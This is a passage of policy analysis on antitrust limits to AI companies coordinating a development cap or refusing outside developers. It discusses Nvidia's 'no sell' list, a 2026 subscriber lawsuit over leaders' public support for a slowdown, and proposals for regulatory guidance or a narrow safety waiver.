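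A company acting alone can usually refuse a customer legally. Nvidia put the suspected diverter of its chips on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to ABC News, and AI developers can close accounts that they think rivals are using for distillation. Companies run a legal risk when they agree with each other to refuse a customer. If a government required the same refusal by law, the companies would only be complying.

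AI companies face legal trouble over much less than a boycott. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers claim that the companies' leaders reached an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. That claim is unproven, and it relies on public statements rather than a signed promise. A cap with penalties for outsiders would give the next plaintiff a much better case.

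Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since an agreement to hold back better products can also protect the profits of the companies that sign it.

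Guidance might be enough for developers to share test results or agree on how to measure capability. A waiver for safety talks could perhaps also cover the cap itself. Neither would normally let the companies punish a developer that refused to join, so a government would still have to withhold chips from it or close the market to it.
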